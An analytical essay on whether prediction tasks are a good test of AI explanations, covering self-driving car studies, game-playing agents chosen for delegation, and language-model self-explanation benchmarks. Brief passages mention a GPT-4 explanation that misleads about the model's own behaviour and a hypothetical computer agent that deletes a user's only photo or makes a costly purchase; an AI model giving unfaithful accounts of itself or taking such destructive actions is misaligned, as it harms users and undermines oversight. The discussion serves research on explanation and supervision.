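Hamid and colleagues illustrate their advice about prediction tasks with someone who is thinking of buying a self-driving car. This person might need to predict whether and when the car will brake if a pedestrian steps into the road, but probably doesn't need to predict its route across town. An explanation could therefore meet their needs even if it left them unable to predict the route.

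The reasoning behind the example is that predicting an agent's next action takes a mental model accurate enough to simulate the agent. This is a demanding standard for an explanation, and only some people need such a model. Hamid and colleagues write that prediction may not have been a very relevant measure even in their own board game study, where the goal was to understand and describe the agent, though it could be relevant if people had to decide whether to let the agent play for them.

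This view is a little convenient, since they reached it after their revised display had failed to improve predictions, and prediction accuracy was one of their three research questions. But the argument doesn't depend on how their study turned out. Its weakness is that it relies on intuition about what buyers need, without evidence from any buyers. Buyers are also an odd choice, because they decide before they take the car into traffic. Figures on how reliably each model brakes for pedestrians might help them more than being able to predict a particular stop. Only people in or near the car when it stops need to predict that stop.

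### Would knowing in advance change anything?

To decide whether a person needs to predict an action, we can ask whether foreseeing it would change what the person does early enough to affect the outcome. This rule fits the example from Hamid and colleagues but goes beyond what they wrote, since they don't offer a general rule.

Braking for a pedestrian passes this test if the person is a driver who has to supervise the car. If they expect the car to brake, they can leave it alone, and if they expect it not to, they should brake themselves. But they have to realise this early enough. Suppose the car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows the car by 7 metres per second every second. The distance they need is

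14 × 1.5 + 14² / (2 × 7) = 21 + 14 = 35 metres

A driver who realises 40 metres from a pedestrian that the car isn't going to brake can stop in time, but one who realises at 25 metres can't. Both drivers could get full marks on a prediction task that allows a minute for each answer.

The percentage of correct predictions is a poor score here too. Suppose the car brakes properly for 998 out of 1,000 pedestrians. Someone who always expects it to brake will be right 99.8% of the time but will miss both failures, the only times the driver has to intervene. Researchers who study braking should report separately how often people predict failures and how often they predict ordinary stops. They should also count false alarms, because a driver who brakes for no reason can cause an accident.

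It also helps a driver to predict when the car will hand back control. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell, 2021) lists this among the things a driver should have an intuition for, along with when the car will perform a given action and where it might fail. The less warning the car gives, the more the driver needs to predict the handover. A driver who didn't expect it can still put down their phone and look at the road if they get ten seconds' notice, but two seconds may not be enough.

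A lane change matters less, but a supervising driver who expects one can check the blind spot or cancel the manoeuvre.

The route usually fails the test, as Hamid and colleagues suggest, but a rider who gets carsick on winding roads, or who must not be late for a hospital appointment, might choose another route or another form of transport. These riders need to know the route, but the car can show it to them before they set off, so a study that made them predict it would be testing a skill they don't need.

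### Predicting when an autopilot changes lane

*AutoPreview* (Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues, 2021) considers a case similar to that of Hamid and colleagues' buyer. It describes a tool for getting to know an autopilot before using it. The person drives while a copy of the autopilot runs in the background, and a display shows what the autopilot would do if it were in control. An owner could use the tool to try out a software update, and a buyer could use it to compare brands. In a small survey by the researchers, 77.3% of people said they would prefer a preview tool before buying or installing an autopilot, and 59.1% said they rarely or never read release notes.

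In the experiment, ten people aged 18 to 30 each watched a three-minute video of a simulated car on a two-lane loop. Five saw the autopilot driving. The other five saw a car supposedly under manual control, with arrows showing when the autopilot would have changed lanes. Everyone then went through eight five-second scenarios and named the moment in each when the autopilot would be most likely to change lanes.

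The preview group was off by an average of 1.00 seconds, against 1.51 seconds for the group that had watched the autopilot drive. This difference is only just significant. With five people in each group, the reported test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.048 on a one-tailed test and about 0.095 on a two-tailed test. Neither group was very accurate. If the lane changes were spread evenly over the five seconds, someone who always named the middle of the scenario would be off by 1.25 seconds on average, which is less than the second group's error.

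None of the five people in the preview group wanted to use the autopilot, compared with two of the five in the other group. The preview group was also less confident in its predictions. Shen and colleagues see both results as signs of a limitation in their tool. But they had programmed the autopilot to change lanes aggressively, so people may have sensibly turned it down because they understood it better. The decision whether to use the autopilot is the outcome that matters to a buyer. Five people per group are too few to show whether the tool affected that decision, but a larger study could measure it directly instead of relying on timing errors.

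The 2021 workshop paper on the same tool describes a display that also forecasts possible collisions, and again reports results from ten people. Its average errors, weighted by people's confidence, are identical to those in *AutoPreview* (0.67 and 1.09 seconds), so it may not be independent evidence.

### The same stop, seen by different people

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a car that brakes suddenly on a clear road. A driver, a robotaxi passenger or an engineer testing the system from inside the car would want to know why it braked, but each would use the answer differently.

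A robotaxi passenger who predicts an abrupt stop can do little more than brace for it, but they may still want an explanation afterwards. *Cars that Explain*, an article about explanations for self-driving cars, describes a hypothetical commuter whose car stops abruptly although they can't see anything in the way. When they ask why, the system plays a recording of a small child chasing a ball towards the car. This explanation answers the commuter's question, even though they couldn't have predicted the stop without seeing the child and may be no better at predicting the next one.

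Research on when a car should speak to its passengers also suggests they don't need advance notice of everything. In *When2Talk* (2026), 41 people aged 19 to 30 explained why they wanted an in-car agent to speak immediately, later or not at all. Their reasons included how serious the event was, what the passenger was doing, and whether the information would still be useful later. A passenger who is happy to hear about an event ten minutes afterwards probably didn't need to predict it. Most participants had never been in an automated vehicle, though, so their preferences may change with experience.

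For passengers, a researcher might measure trust instead of prediction. In *Why Not Explain?*, Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues studied 101 people to see how different types of explanation affected factors related to trust. Reassuring a passenger who can't take over is a reasonable goal, as long as the car is trustworthy.

A pedestrian at the kerb has the strongest need to predict braking, because they will step out only if they expect the car to stop. They also have the least chance to learn from an explanation, since they can't see the dashboard, have had no tutorial, and may find that the next car runs different software. An explanation for them would have to be something like a light on the front of the car. Asking pedestrians to predict whether the car will stop is a very direct test of such a signal. This prediction is also counterfactual, because the pedestrian needs to know what the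 car would do *if* they stepped out.

### Right about the cyclist, wrong about the reason

Experiments with a real car show that a prediction test can miss something important even when the person tested is a supervising driver, who seems ideal for it. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues tested a method called CW-Net with an experienced safety driver, on a closed course and a private lot.

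The car's planner is a neural network that generates several possible trajectories, scores each one for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the best. Kenny and colleagues modified the planner so that the scores depend only on a set of concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". A display in the car shows the probability the planner gives to each concept. The display is a faithful explanation of the planner because the planner uses those probabilities to choose its trajectory.

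In one test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver assumed that the zone was the cause. The display indicated that the parked cars nearby were the cause. Because of this, the driver manually drove the car away from them, and it started driving itself again.

The cyclist tests are harder to fit into a prediction task. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, as the driver expected, but the display gave "close to cyclist" a probability below 1%. The driver noticed this over time and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later found that the planner lacked suitable input about cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. A separate, rule-based safety system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

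Both before and after noticing the display, the driver would have correctly predicted that the car would stop, but how much they relied on it to stop changed. So it isn't quite enough to ask whether foreseeing an action would change the driver's behaviour. A supervising driver also needs to know how likely their prediction is to be wrong, especially at a higher speed or in a situation they haven't seen.

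This case involves one driver and no comparison group, so the driver might have become more cautious anyway. The concepts can also be wrong about the road. On recorded driving data, CW-Net's concept labels had an average precision of 23%, so most of the concepts it reported didn't match the correct labels. A concept that is wrong about the road can still explain the planner's choice, but a driver may not realise this.

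Kenny and colleagues ran a follow-up study in which 120 people online read about the same events and rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken idea. The average rating was 3.37 for people who saw the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 for people who saw a generic one, a very large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. But the CW-Net explanation more or less contradicted the mistaken idea, so the lower agreement is unsurprising. The researchers didn't ask participants to predict anything.

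*Nature* published a new version of the research in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that online participants in this version did become significantly better at predicting the car. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether drivers would gain this insight early enough to intervene reliably. Testing this would take a study in which people have to act under time pressure.

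### What an accident investigator needs

An investigator already knows what the car did and needs to know what caused it, so asking them to predict the action would be pointless. In the cyclist tests, the display would have shown that the planner was not responding to the cyclist, but not which system stopped the car.

Investigators make another kind of prediction to test possible causes. In a third test by Kenny and colleagues, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the display showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers found out which explanation was right by removing the cone, after which the car still stopped in the same place. Predicting another stop with the cone in place would not have tested the explanations, because anyone who had watched a few stops could have done it, whether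 or not they blamed the cone.

"Why" can ask for a reason or a cause. If a car stops for a cyclist, the reason might be to let the cyclist pass, while the cause might be that an emergency system detected an object ahead. Hamid and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Schraagen and colleagues in which people understood a self-driving car's decisions best when the explanation combined reasons and causes. People also readily supply their own reasons, as the title of *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) indicates. The safety driver naturally did this with the cyclist at first, but the planner didn't have the purpose the driver attributed to it. A passenger may be satisfied with a reason, but an investigator needs the cause, even if it is harder to follow.

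### When the goal is mixed or nobody states it

This division oversimplifies people's needs. Someone reading a book in a car that can hand back control is a passenger until the car signals them to take over, and then has a few seconds to start driving. CW-Net's developers want it to help drivers anticipate the car's mistakes, and hope it will also build passengers' trust and help engineers improve the planner. A single prediction score can't show whether it does all three.

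Drivers may not separate understanding from prediction either. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, people's sense that they understood the car often depended on how predictable its actions were. This supports measuring prediction for drivers, although feeling that you understand a car isn't the same as understanding it. The safety driver, for example, could easily have felt they understood the stops for the cyclist. Some participants in the study also felt less responsible on straight, monotonous roads and more responsible in risky situations such as overtaking. A car that is usually easy to predict might therefore leave its driver less prepared when it becomes hard to predict.

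Researchers could also use Hamid and colleagues' argument as an excuse, saying after their display fails to improve predictions that it was only meant to support understanding. They should therefore state in advance which predictions should improve, who the explanation is for, which of the agent's decisions concerns that person, and what the person should do differently.

### Beyond cars

Surveys of people who build and use other AI systems also suggest that the right measure depends on the use. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 members of the public with investment experience to rate 12 properties of explanations from 1 to 5. Each expert considered one of five systems, which gave advice on matters such as loans, hiring or medical diagnosis, and the public considered one for personal investment.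 They rated each property separately for several uses of an explanation. These are the combined averages for four of the properties and three of the uses:

| Property of the explanation | Judging what the system can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to how the system works | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Covers everything the system uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
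| Shows how certain the system is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |

The three uses roughly match a car's buyer, its supervising driver and an accident investigator. For auditing, people cared most about faithfulness and were more willing to put up with a difficult explanation. For making decisions, they gave the highest rating to knowing how certain the system is. Liao and colleagues point out that the usual simulation test, in which people predict the system's output, doesn't measure this. A person relying on that output needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. They suggest asking people directly whether an output is uncertain. In the cyclist tests, asking a question like "How sure are you that it will stop?" could have revealed the driver's change of mind when asking "Will it stop?" could not.

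Participants also wanted to be told an explanation's limits, and rated this above 4 for every use. This is useful in cases like the cyclist tests, where the display covered the planner but not the safety system that stopped the car.

These ratings are opinions from a small sample, and none of the systems was a car or any other agent that chooses a series of actions. The 12 properties didn't include helping people predict the system, so the survey can't show directly where prediction matters. It gives better evidence that people's priorities change with the use than of how much they change.

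In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) looked more closely at what people would do with an explanation. They interviewed nine doctors about how they would use a mock-up of an AI system that recommended drug doses, and five teachers about how they would use one that placed students in computer science courses. From the interviews, the researchers catalogued 60 actions and 12 kinds of information that people would rely on to take them.

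Some of the actions take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and others outside it, such as calling a pharmacist or talking to a student's caregiver. A doctor deciding whether to call the pharmacist about a dose has to judge the current recommendation, and predicting the next one wouldn't help much.

The catalogue also includes changes in what people believe. When the interviewers asked one doctor how they would use information about the variables behind a recommendation, the doctor struggled to name an action and said they would trust the application more. A test that measures only what a person would do differently can miss this kind of effect. Greater trust may affect whether the doctor follows later recommendations, but a passenger who feels calmer benefits even if they never act on it. An explanation can be worth having even if it changes nobody's actions, though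 a prediction score is then unlikely to show its value.

Mansi and colleagues recommend that developers write down the action they expect each piece of information to prompt, and check whether people take it. For the safety driver, that action could be switching on self-driving mode at a lower speed after seeing that the planner isn't responding to cyclists. A researcher could measure this with a speedometer, without asking the driver to predict anything.

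## What must you foresee before letting an agent play for you?

Hamid and colleagues also write that the ability to simulate what the agent in their board game would do in certain situations might have been "extremely relevant" if they had asked people to decide whether it should "play future games on their behalf".

Someone who delegates a game to an agent gives up control before the first move, so they can't act on a prediction about move 9 the way a supervising driver can act on a prediction about braking. They only have to decide whether to hand over the game, and to which agent. Few people would choose a player they find baffling, but several kinds of foresight could help them decide. They could predict each move the agent will make, its general style, the situations in which it plays badly, or how often it wins. Most experiments on choosing an agent have tested whether people can judge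 how well it plays.

### Picking a player from its highlights

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, showed people short videos of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to select one to play on their behalf. Watching whole games takes a long time and much of what happens is dull, so they wrote a program to pick out an agent's most important moments, much as a sports scout puts together clips of a promising player. A moment is important if the agent's choice of action makes a big difference to the reward it expects:

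I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose the agent is in an empty corridor and values its four possible directions at 50, 49, 48 and 47. The importance of that moment is the highest value minus the lowest, which is 3. If a ghost is beside the agent and the values are 50, 48, 45 and 5, the importance is 45, so the program would select the second moment over the first. Each video had five clips, which showed the important moments and the moves around them.

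The researchers trained three agents for different lengths of time to produce a good, a mediocre and a poor one. In the first experiment, 40 people compared every pair of agents using highlights, random clips, and clips from the start of the agent's play, and earned a bonus for choosing well. They picked the better agent significantly more often with the highlights than with the other videos. In a second experiment with 48 people, a version of the program that avoided near-identical clips worked even better, especially for the two agents closest in ability.

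One weakness of this method is that it relies on the agent's own estimates. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous may value all four directions about equally when a ghost is beside it, and the program would skip that moment. The highlights could therefore leave out the mistakes that someone choosing an agent most needs to see.

Huber, Weitz and André (2021) repeated the task with 133 people, this time with agents based on neural networks. One of the three agents learned from the normal game score, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. For each pair of agents, people watched videos with the score hidden and chose the agent they would like to play for them. They earned ten cents if that agent had the higher average score.

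Their program measured importance as the gap between the best action and the second-best, rather than the worst. Some of the game's nine actions had nearly the same effect, and the agents had tried certain actions so rarely that their lowest estimates were unreliable. The revised measure favours moments when only one action is good. The moment beside the ghost would now have an importance of only 50 − 48 = 2, because three of the four directions are safe.

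Some participants also saw saliency maps in green over the video. In a separate task, all participants chose the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones.

| Video | Better agent chosen | Strategy score, all three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Highlights | 70% | 2.50 |
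| Highlights with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random clips did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and highlights helped considerably (p = 0.014). The p-value appears to come from a one-tailed test, but doubling it still gives a significant result.

Among people who saw random clips, those with maps chose the better agent more often (p = 0.062) but had lower strategy scores. The published test checked only for an improvement in strategy scores and gave a p-value of 0.965. A test for harm would have given about 0.035. Neither result is strong, but together they suggest that an explanation could help people choose an agent while making them worse at saying what it is trying to do. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation helps people choose should therefore test that directly.

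Some people in the pilot studies also misread the maps. When an agent hadn't yet learned which information was important, its attention was spread over many parts of the screen, and these people thought it was good because it seemed to be considering more information. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaces the maps with reward decomposition, the method behind the reward bars in the tank game, because of the poor results.

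Two agents can also be hard to compare from separate highlight videos, because each video may show different situations. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) proposes showing people the situations in which two agents disagree about what to do. If both agents would flee from a ghost, seeing them do it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### Ranking six players

The study by Dodge and colleagues that introduced the board game displays was also about choosing between agents, but it used more of them. A buyer who finds the best self-driving car too expensive may need to know which is second or third best, so the researchers asked ten people to rank six agents from best to worst. Each person had up to two hours to watch the agents play one another, look at the displays and think aloud.

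The researchers established the true order by running a tournament in which every pair of agents played 1,000 games. For each person's list, they then added up how many places each agent was from its true rank. Two of the ten people had a perfect order, and the average total error was about four places. A random order would be off by 11.7 places on average, and a reversed one by 18. Seven people identified the best agent and seven the worst, but people often mixed up the agents in the middle.

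The middle agents were hard to rank because the third-best won only 526 of its 1,000 games against the fourth-best. You would need to watch about 1,400 games to be reasonably confident, from results alone, that a player who wins 52.6% of them is the better one. An explanation could be most useful here, if it reveals something about the agents that a handful of results can't. One of the two people with a perfect ranking put the third agent above the fourth because its decisions in the charts made more sense to them. That is encouraging, but one person choosing between two agents could easily be lucky.

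Watching more games also seemed to help. The four people who watched many games quickly placed an average of 4.25 agents correctly, while the five who studied fewer games more closely averaged only two. But the first group included both people with perfect rankings, and its other two members placed just five agents correctly between them. With so few people, the difference might reflect the skill of two participants rather than their approach.

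Still, the number of games matters because a single result can mislead. One person who ranked the agents perfectly saw the best agent lose to the worst once but beat it four times. Another person ranked the best agent too low after studying it in only one game, which it lost.

Even a perfect ranking may not identify the right agent for a particular game, since an agent's success depends on its opponent. In the tournament, the fourth-best agent beat the fifth-best in 592 of 1,000 games. But against an opponent that chose squares at random, the fifth-best agent won 81.4% of the time and the fourth-best 73.0%. Someone who expects to face weak opponents might do better with the lower-ranked agent.

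Dodge and colleagues developed the ranking task partly because predicting individual moves gives noisy results. They compare the task to a coach choosing a team from practice sessions before many results are available. The coach must judge how players will do in future matches, including in situations that practice hasn't covered.

None of these experiments shows whether people who are better at predicting an agent's moves are also better at choosing an agent to play for them. To test Hamid and colleagues' suggestion directly, researchers would have to give the same people both tasks and compare their scores.

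### Why a stronger player is hard to predict

A thought experiment also gives reason to doubt that a person must foresee an agent's moves before delegating to it. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell how their moves would differ, so in any given position he would predict the same move for both players, the one that looks best to him. But he would still expect Kasparov to win.

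A next-move test could not detect Yudkowsky's correct belief about which player is better, because he would mispredict both players' moves. Asking him who will win would be enough to show it.

Yudkowsky has also argued that you can't fully predict a player who is much better than you. If you could predict Kasparov's move in every position, you could play as well as he does by making the same moves. So if an agent plays far better than you can, there must be positions where you can't predict its move.

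This is a serious problem for requiring people to predict an agent's moves accurately before they delegate to it. The agents that meet this requirement most easily might be those that play no better than the person choosing them. Such an agent could still save that person time, but anyone who wants a stronger player has to accept some moves they didn't predict.

But the argument only rules out predicting *every* move. Many chess moves are easy to foresee, such as recapturing a piece when every alternative loses. If you could predict 95% of a grandmaster's moves, you would be wrong about two moves on average in a 40-move game, and those could be the moves that win it. So you could predict most of a grandmaster's moves and still be a much weaker player.

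An agent can be unpredictable and still play badly. The worst agent in the tournament won only 48% of its games against an opponent that played at random, and someone might be unable to predict either one. You need some other reason to expect an agent to win, such as its record against similar opponents.

Finally, you can know important things about a stronger player without knowing its next move. You might know that it always runs short of time in long games, that it never risks more than a fixed stake, or that it has a weakness it doesn't correct. An explanation that reveals such limits could be very useful to someone choosing a player, even if it doesn't change their prediction score.

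### A predictable agent or a better one?

An invented example shows when predictability is worth having. Two agents can play a game for you, and you gain $10 for each win and lose $10 for each loss. You can predict every move one agent makes, but it wins only 50% of its games. The stronger agent wins 80%, but you can't predict its moves.

If you have to play every game, the stronger agent is the better choice, because predicting the weaker agent's moves doesn't let you avoid its losses. The stronger agent earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = $6 per game, while the weaker, predictable agent earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = $0.

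Now suppose you can inspect each starting position and decline to play. Suppose also that you understand the predictable agent and its opponents well enough to spot every game it would lose. You let it play only the half it will win, so it earns an average of 0.5 × 10 = $5 per game offered. You can't tell which games the stronger agent will lose, so it still plays them all and earns an average of $6.

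The stronger agent is still slightly better, but it wouldn't be if losses were expensive enough. If a loss costs L dollars, the stronger agent earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × L = 8 − 0.2L dollars per game, which is less than $5 when L is more than 15.

A limit on how many games you can afford to lose matters too. Suppose you must lose no more than two of the next ten games on offer:

| Situation | Predictable agent | Stronger agent |
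|---|---|---|
| Average earnings, must play every game, $10 loss | $0 | $6 |
| Average earnings, may decline games, $10 loss | $5 | $6 |
| Average earnings, may decline games, $20 loss | $5 | $4 |
| Chance of at most two losses, must play every game | 5% | 68% |
| Chance of at most two losses, may decline games | 100% | 68% |

The limit makes the stronger agent even more attractive if you have to play every game, but if you can decline games, only the predictable agent is sure to stay within the limit. Prediction is valuable here because you can use it to decide when not to play. If you couldn't decline a game or step in, prediction would be of no use once you knew how often each agent wins.

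Some losses may also be much larger than others. Suppose the stronger agent loses $300 in one game out of a hundred, and its other losses still cost $10. It would earn 8 − 1.9 − 3 = $3.10 per game on average, which looks fine if you have plenty of money. But over 50 games there is about a 39% chance of at least one $300 loss. If you can't afford that, you shouldn't let it play without some protection.

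You still don't need to predict all its moves. It would be enough to recognise the positions that lead to the $300 losses, or to know that a rule prevents it from staking more than $20. For this purpose, a researcher should ask what the agent might do in those positions and how much it could lose. Average prediction accuracy across all its moves would mostly measure how well people predict moves that make little difference.

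### Knowing when the agent will fail

Hamid and colleagues' claim is more convincing if "certain situations" means situations like these. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues similarly ask whether you would let an agent make decisions for you and, if the answer is "not always", in what circumstances you would. To answer the second question, you need to know where the agent's faults lie, which you can't learn from an overall pass or fail.

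Dodge and colleagues tested After-Action Review for AI, a process adapted from the US Army's method for reviewing its own performance. People go over what happened, why it happened and how the agent could do better. In the study, people who followed this process found more faults than people who had the same explanations without it, and a higher proportion of the faults they reported were real. The result is useful for delegation because a person who knows an agent's faults can avoid giving it tasks it is likely to fail.

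Some faults are easier to learn than others. A 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, summarised by Hamid and colleagues, examined an AI system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. The study found that people worked better with an AI when its errors followed a simpler and more predictable pattern. An agent that fails whenever it has fewer than ten seconds to move has a simple boundary. People will find an agent's mistakes harder to anticipate if it fails only when several conditions combine, or fails partly at random.

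Imagine an agent that answers questions on four equally common topics. It gets 98%, 95% and 87% right on three of them but only 40% on the fourth, for an average of 80%. You would get 70% right on the fourth topic. If you give the agent everything, 80% of the answers will be correct. If you answer the fourth topic yourself, this rises to 87.5%. To get this benefit, you have to know which topic the agent is bad at, but you don't have to predict any of its answers.

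People may not notice such differences without help. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied how people estimate an AI's ability. They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right and how many another player had. Some believed the other player was a person, and others were told it was an AI. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic was similar to that of the human players.

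A third of the participants received no feedback on their estimates. On average, they expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. People who learned the real scores after each set adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets. But after all 16 sets, they still slightly overrated the AI relative to people, rating the more accurate AI players about 0.6 questions higher than the more accurate human players.

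Kelly and colleagues modelled these estimates with item response theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the player's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, it is about 73%. The researchers extended this approach to the ability people *think* a player has and the difficulty they *think* it faces, to study whether people believe an AI has a single level of general ability or different strengths.

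They found that people expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of problem than another person's would. This expectation could lead someone to delegate the wrong tasks. In the invented example, a person might correctly estimate that the agent gets 80% of answers right overall and still give it the fourth topic.

Estimating success in this way seems closer to what a delegator needs than predicting the exact answer. You can judge that an agent will probably get a mathematics question right without being able to solve it yourself. But the estimate is useful only if it is higher for cases the agent handles well than for cases it doesn't. Someone who always says "80%" may be right on average and still not know when to step in.

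If you play alongside an agent instead of handing it the whole game, you may need to predict at least the moves that affect your own. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that a highly accurate AI can make a team perform worse if people find its behaviour unpredictable. The stronger agent in the example wins 80% of its games when it plays alone, but you can't infer from that how it would do with a human partner who keeps misjudging its plans.

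### Beyond winning a game

People may also care how an agent plays, even when it doesn't affect the result. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) examines trade-offs between performance and people's preferences, using five agents that adapt to a human partner in different ways and to different degrees. Someone who delegates a game may similarly prefer an agent that plays politely or avoids reckless attacks, especially if it plays under their name. To choose such an agent, they need a good idea of how it usually behaves, and correctly predicting its next move would tell them very little about that.

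The same distinction applies to an AI agent that does errands on a computer. Suppose you ask a language-model agent to order a replacement part for your washing machine. It might take 60 steps, such as opening pages, comparing prices and filling in forms, before it places the order. You care whether it buys the right part, how much it spends and whether the part can be returned, but probably not which page it opens third.

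If a researcher scored predictions of every step equally, someone could score 98% by correctly predicting 59 of the 60 steps, yet miss the purchase, the only step that cost them money. Similarly, if you asked the agent to clear space on your computer, you might predict every folder it opens but not that it will delete your only copy of a photograph.

In both cases, you could reduce what you need to predict by limiting what the agent may do. A spending limit caps the cost of a bad purchase, and a backup lets you recover a deleted file. You could also require the agent to show you the order or the list of files before it goes ahead. You would then need to recognise a mistake rather than foresee it, which is usually easier, provided you read what you approve. Without such protections, you would need to test before delegating whether you can predict a purchase or deletion that you would have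 refused.

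## What does prediction measure when the system is a language model?

You can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which you can't do with the tic-tac-toe agent. The model will write an explanation in plain English, but nothing guarantees that this text describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't easily compare it with the model's inner workings, so many of them check whether it helps someone predict the model. The test usually goes like this:

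1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Researchers write a related question, or have another language model write one.
3. A predictor, which can be a person or a second language model, sees the first question and answer and guesses how the model will answer the related question.
4. The predictor guesses again after reading the explanation.
5. The researchers put the related question to the model and score both guesses.

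This is counterfactual simulation in its later sense, and the changed question makes it harder for the explanation to give the answer away.

*Self-CTRL* gives an example of why someone might want explanations that pass this test. Suppose a model explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The rule would be silly, but an auditor who knew it could predict which harmless requests the model would refuse and which harmful ones it would allow.

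### A BLT in Casablanca

The test took its current form in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's main example, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. Anyone reading this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too. But when the researchers asked, GPT-4 answered no, so its explanation was misleading about GPT-4 even though it was accurate about Morocco.

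Chen and colleagues gave each explanation two scores. Precision is how often the model's answers match what a person would infer from the explanation:

precision = (1 / |C\*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

Here C\* is the set of related questions whose answers a person can infer from the explanation, h(x′) is the answer the person infers for question x′, and o(x′) is the model's answer. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If a researcher generates ten related questions, a person can infer answers to six of them, and the model gives the inferred answer to five of those six, precision is 5/6, or 83%.

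Generality is how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″)

where α is the similarity between two of the questions, averaged over all pairs. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words they contain between them, ignoring words like "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three words out of six, so their similarity is 0.5. An explanation that settles only questions like these is less general than one that also settles questions about other foods and other cities.

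People don't always agree on what an explanation implies about a model's other answers. When a model compared lifespans to explain why monkeys don't outlive humans, some participants thought the explanation implied what the model would say about whether turtles outlive sharks, and others didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore told participants to infer an answer only if it followed from the explanation, filling in missing facts from their own general knowledge. But the model may rely on different assumptions. If it treats pigs as carnivores, it could explain that omnivores can use chopsticks, deny that pigs can, and still be consistent.

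On yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, precision averaged about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This average covers only the questions that participants thought the explanation settled, a little under 60% of those generated. The study also didn't compare participants with people who hadn't seen the explanation, so we can't tell from this figure how much the explanation helped.

An explanation's precision was almost uncorrelated (0.012) with how plausible people found it. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict. I expect the true correlation is somewhat higher, because a precision score based on about six questions is very noisy, but there is no sign of a strong link.

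### Must a faithful explanation help?

*ALMANACS*, the 2023 set of tests, gives an argument for why this kind of test should work. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the behaviour, and complete if it covers all of the behaviour. Someone with a totally faithful and complete explanation could work out what the model would do with a new input. So an explanation that doesn't help anyone predict the model can't be both faithful and complete.

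This is sound if the predictor can use the explanation. A person couldn't use a full list of the model's weights, for example. The argument also has little bearing on explanations that are faithful but incomplete, and nearly all short explanations are incomplete. If a short explanation doesn't help the predictor, it may be false, it may omit whatever mattered for the new question, or the predictor may have been unable to apply it.

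An explanation can help with prediction without being faithful. If a model usually gets calculus questions right, a good calculus lesson will help you predict its answers even though the lesson contains no information about the model. The *ALMANACS* benchmark therefore uses questions with no objectively correct answer, on topics such as moral dilemmas, hiring and power-seeking.

The predictor was GPT-4. For each new question, it saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, with or without explanations, and estimated the probability that the model would say yes. The main score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate:

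KL = y · ln(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) · ln((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ))

where y is the model's probability of saying yes and ŷ is the predictor's estimate. For example, estimating 60% when the true probability is 80% scores 0.09.

The researchers tried four kinds of explanation on two small models, and none reliably helped GPT-4. For one model, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For the other, it averaged 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them.

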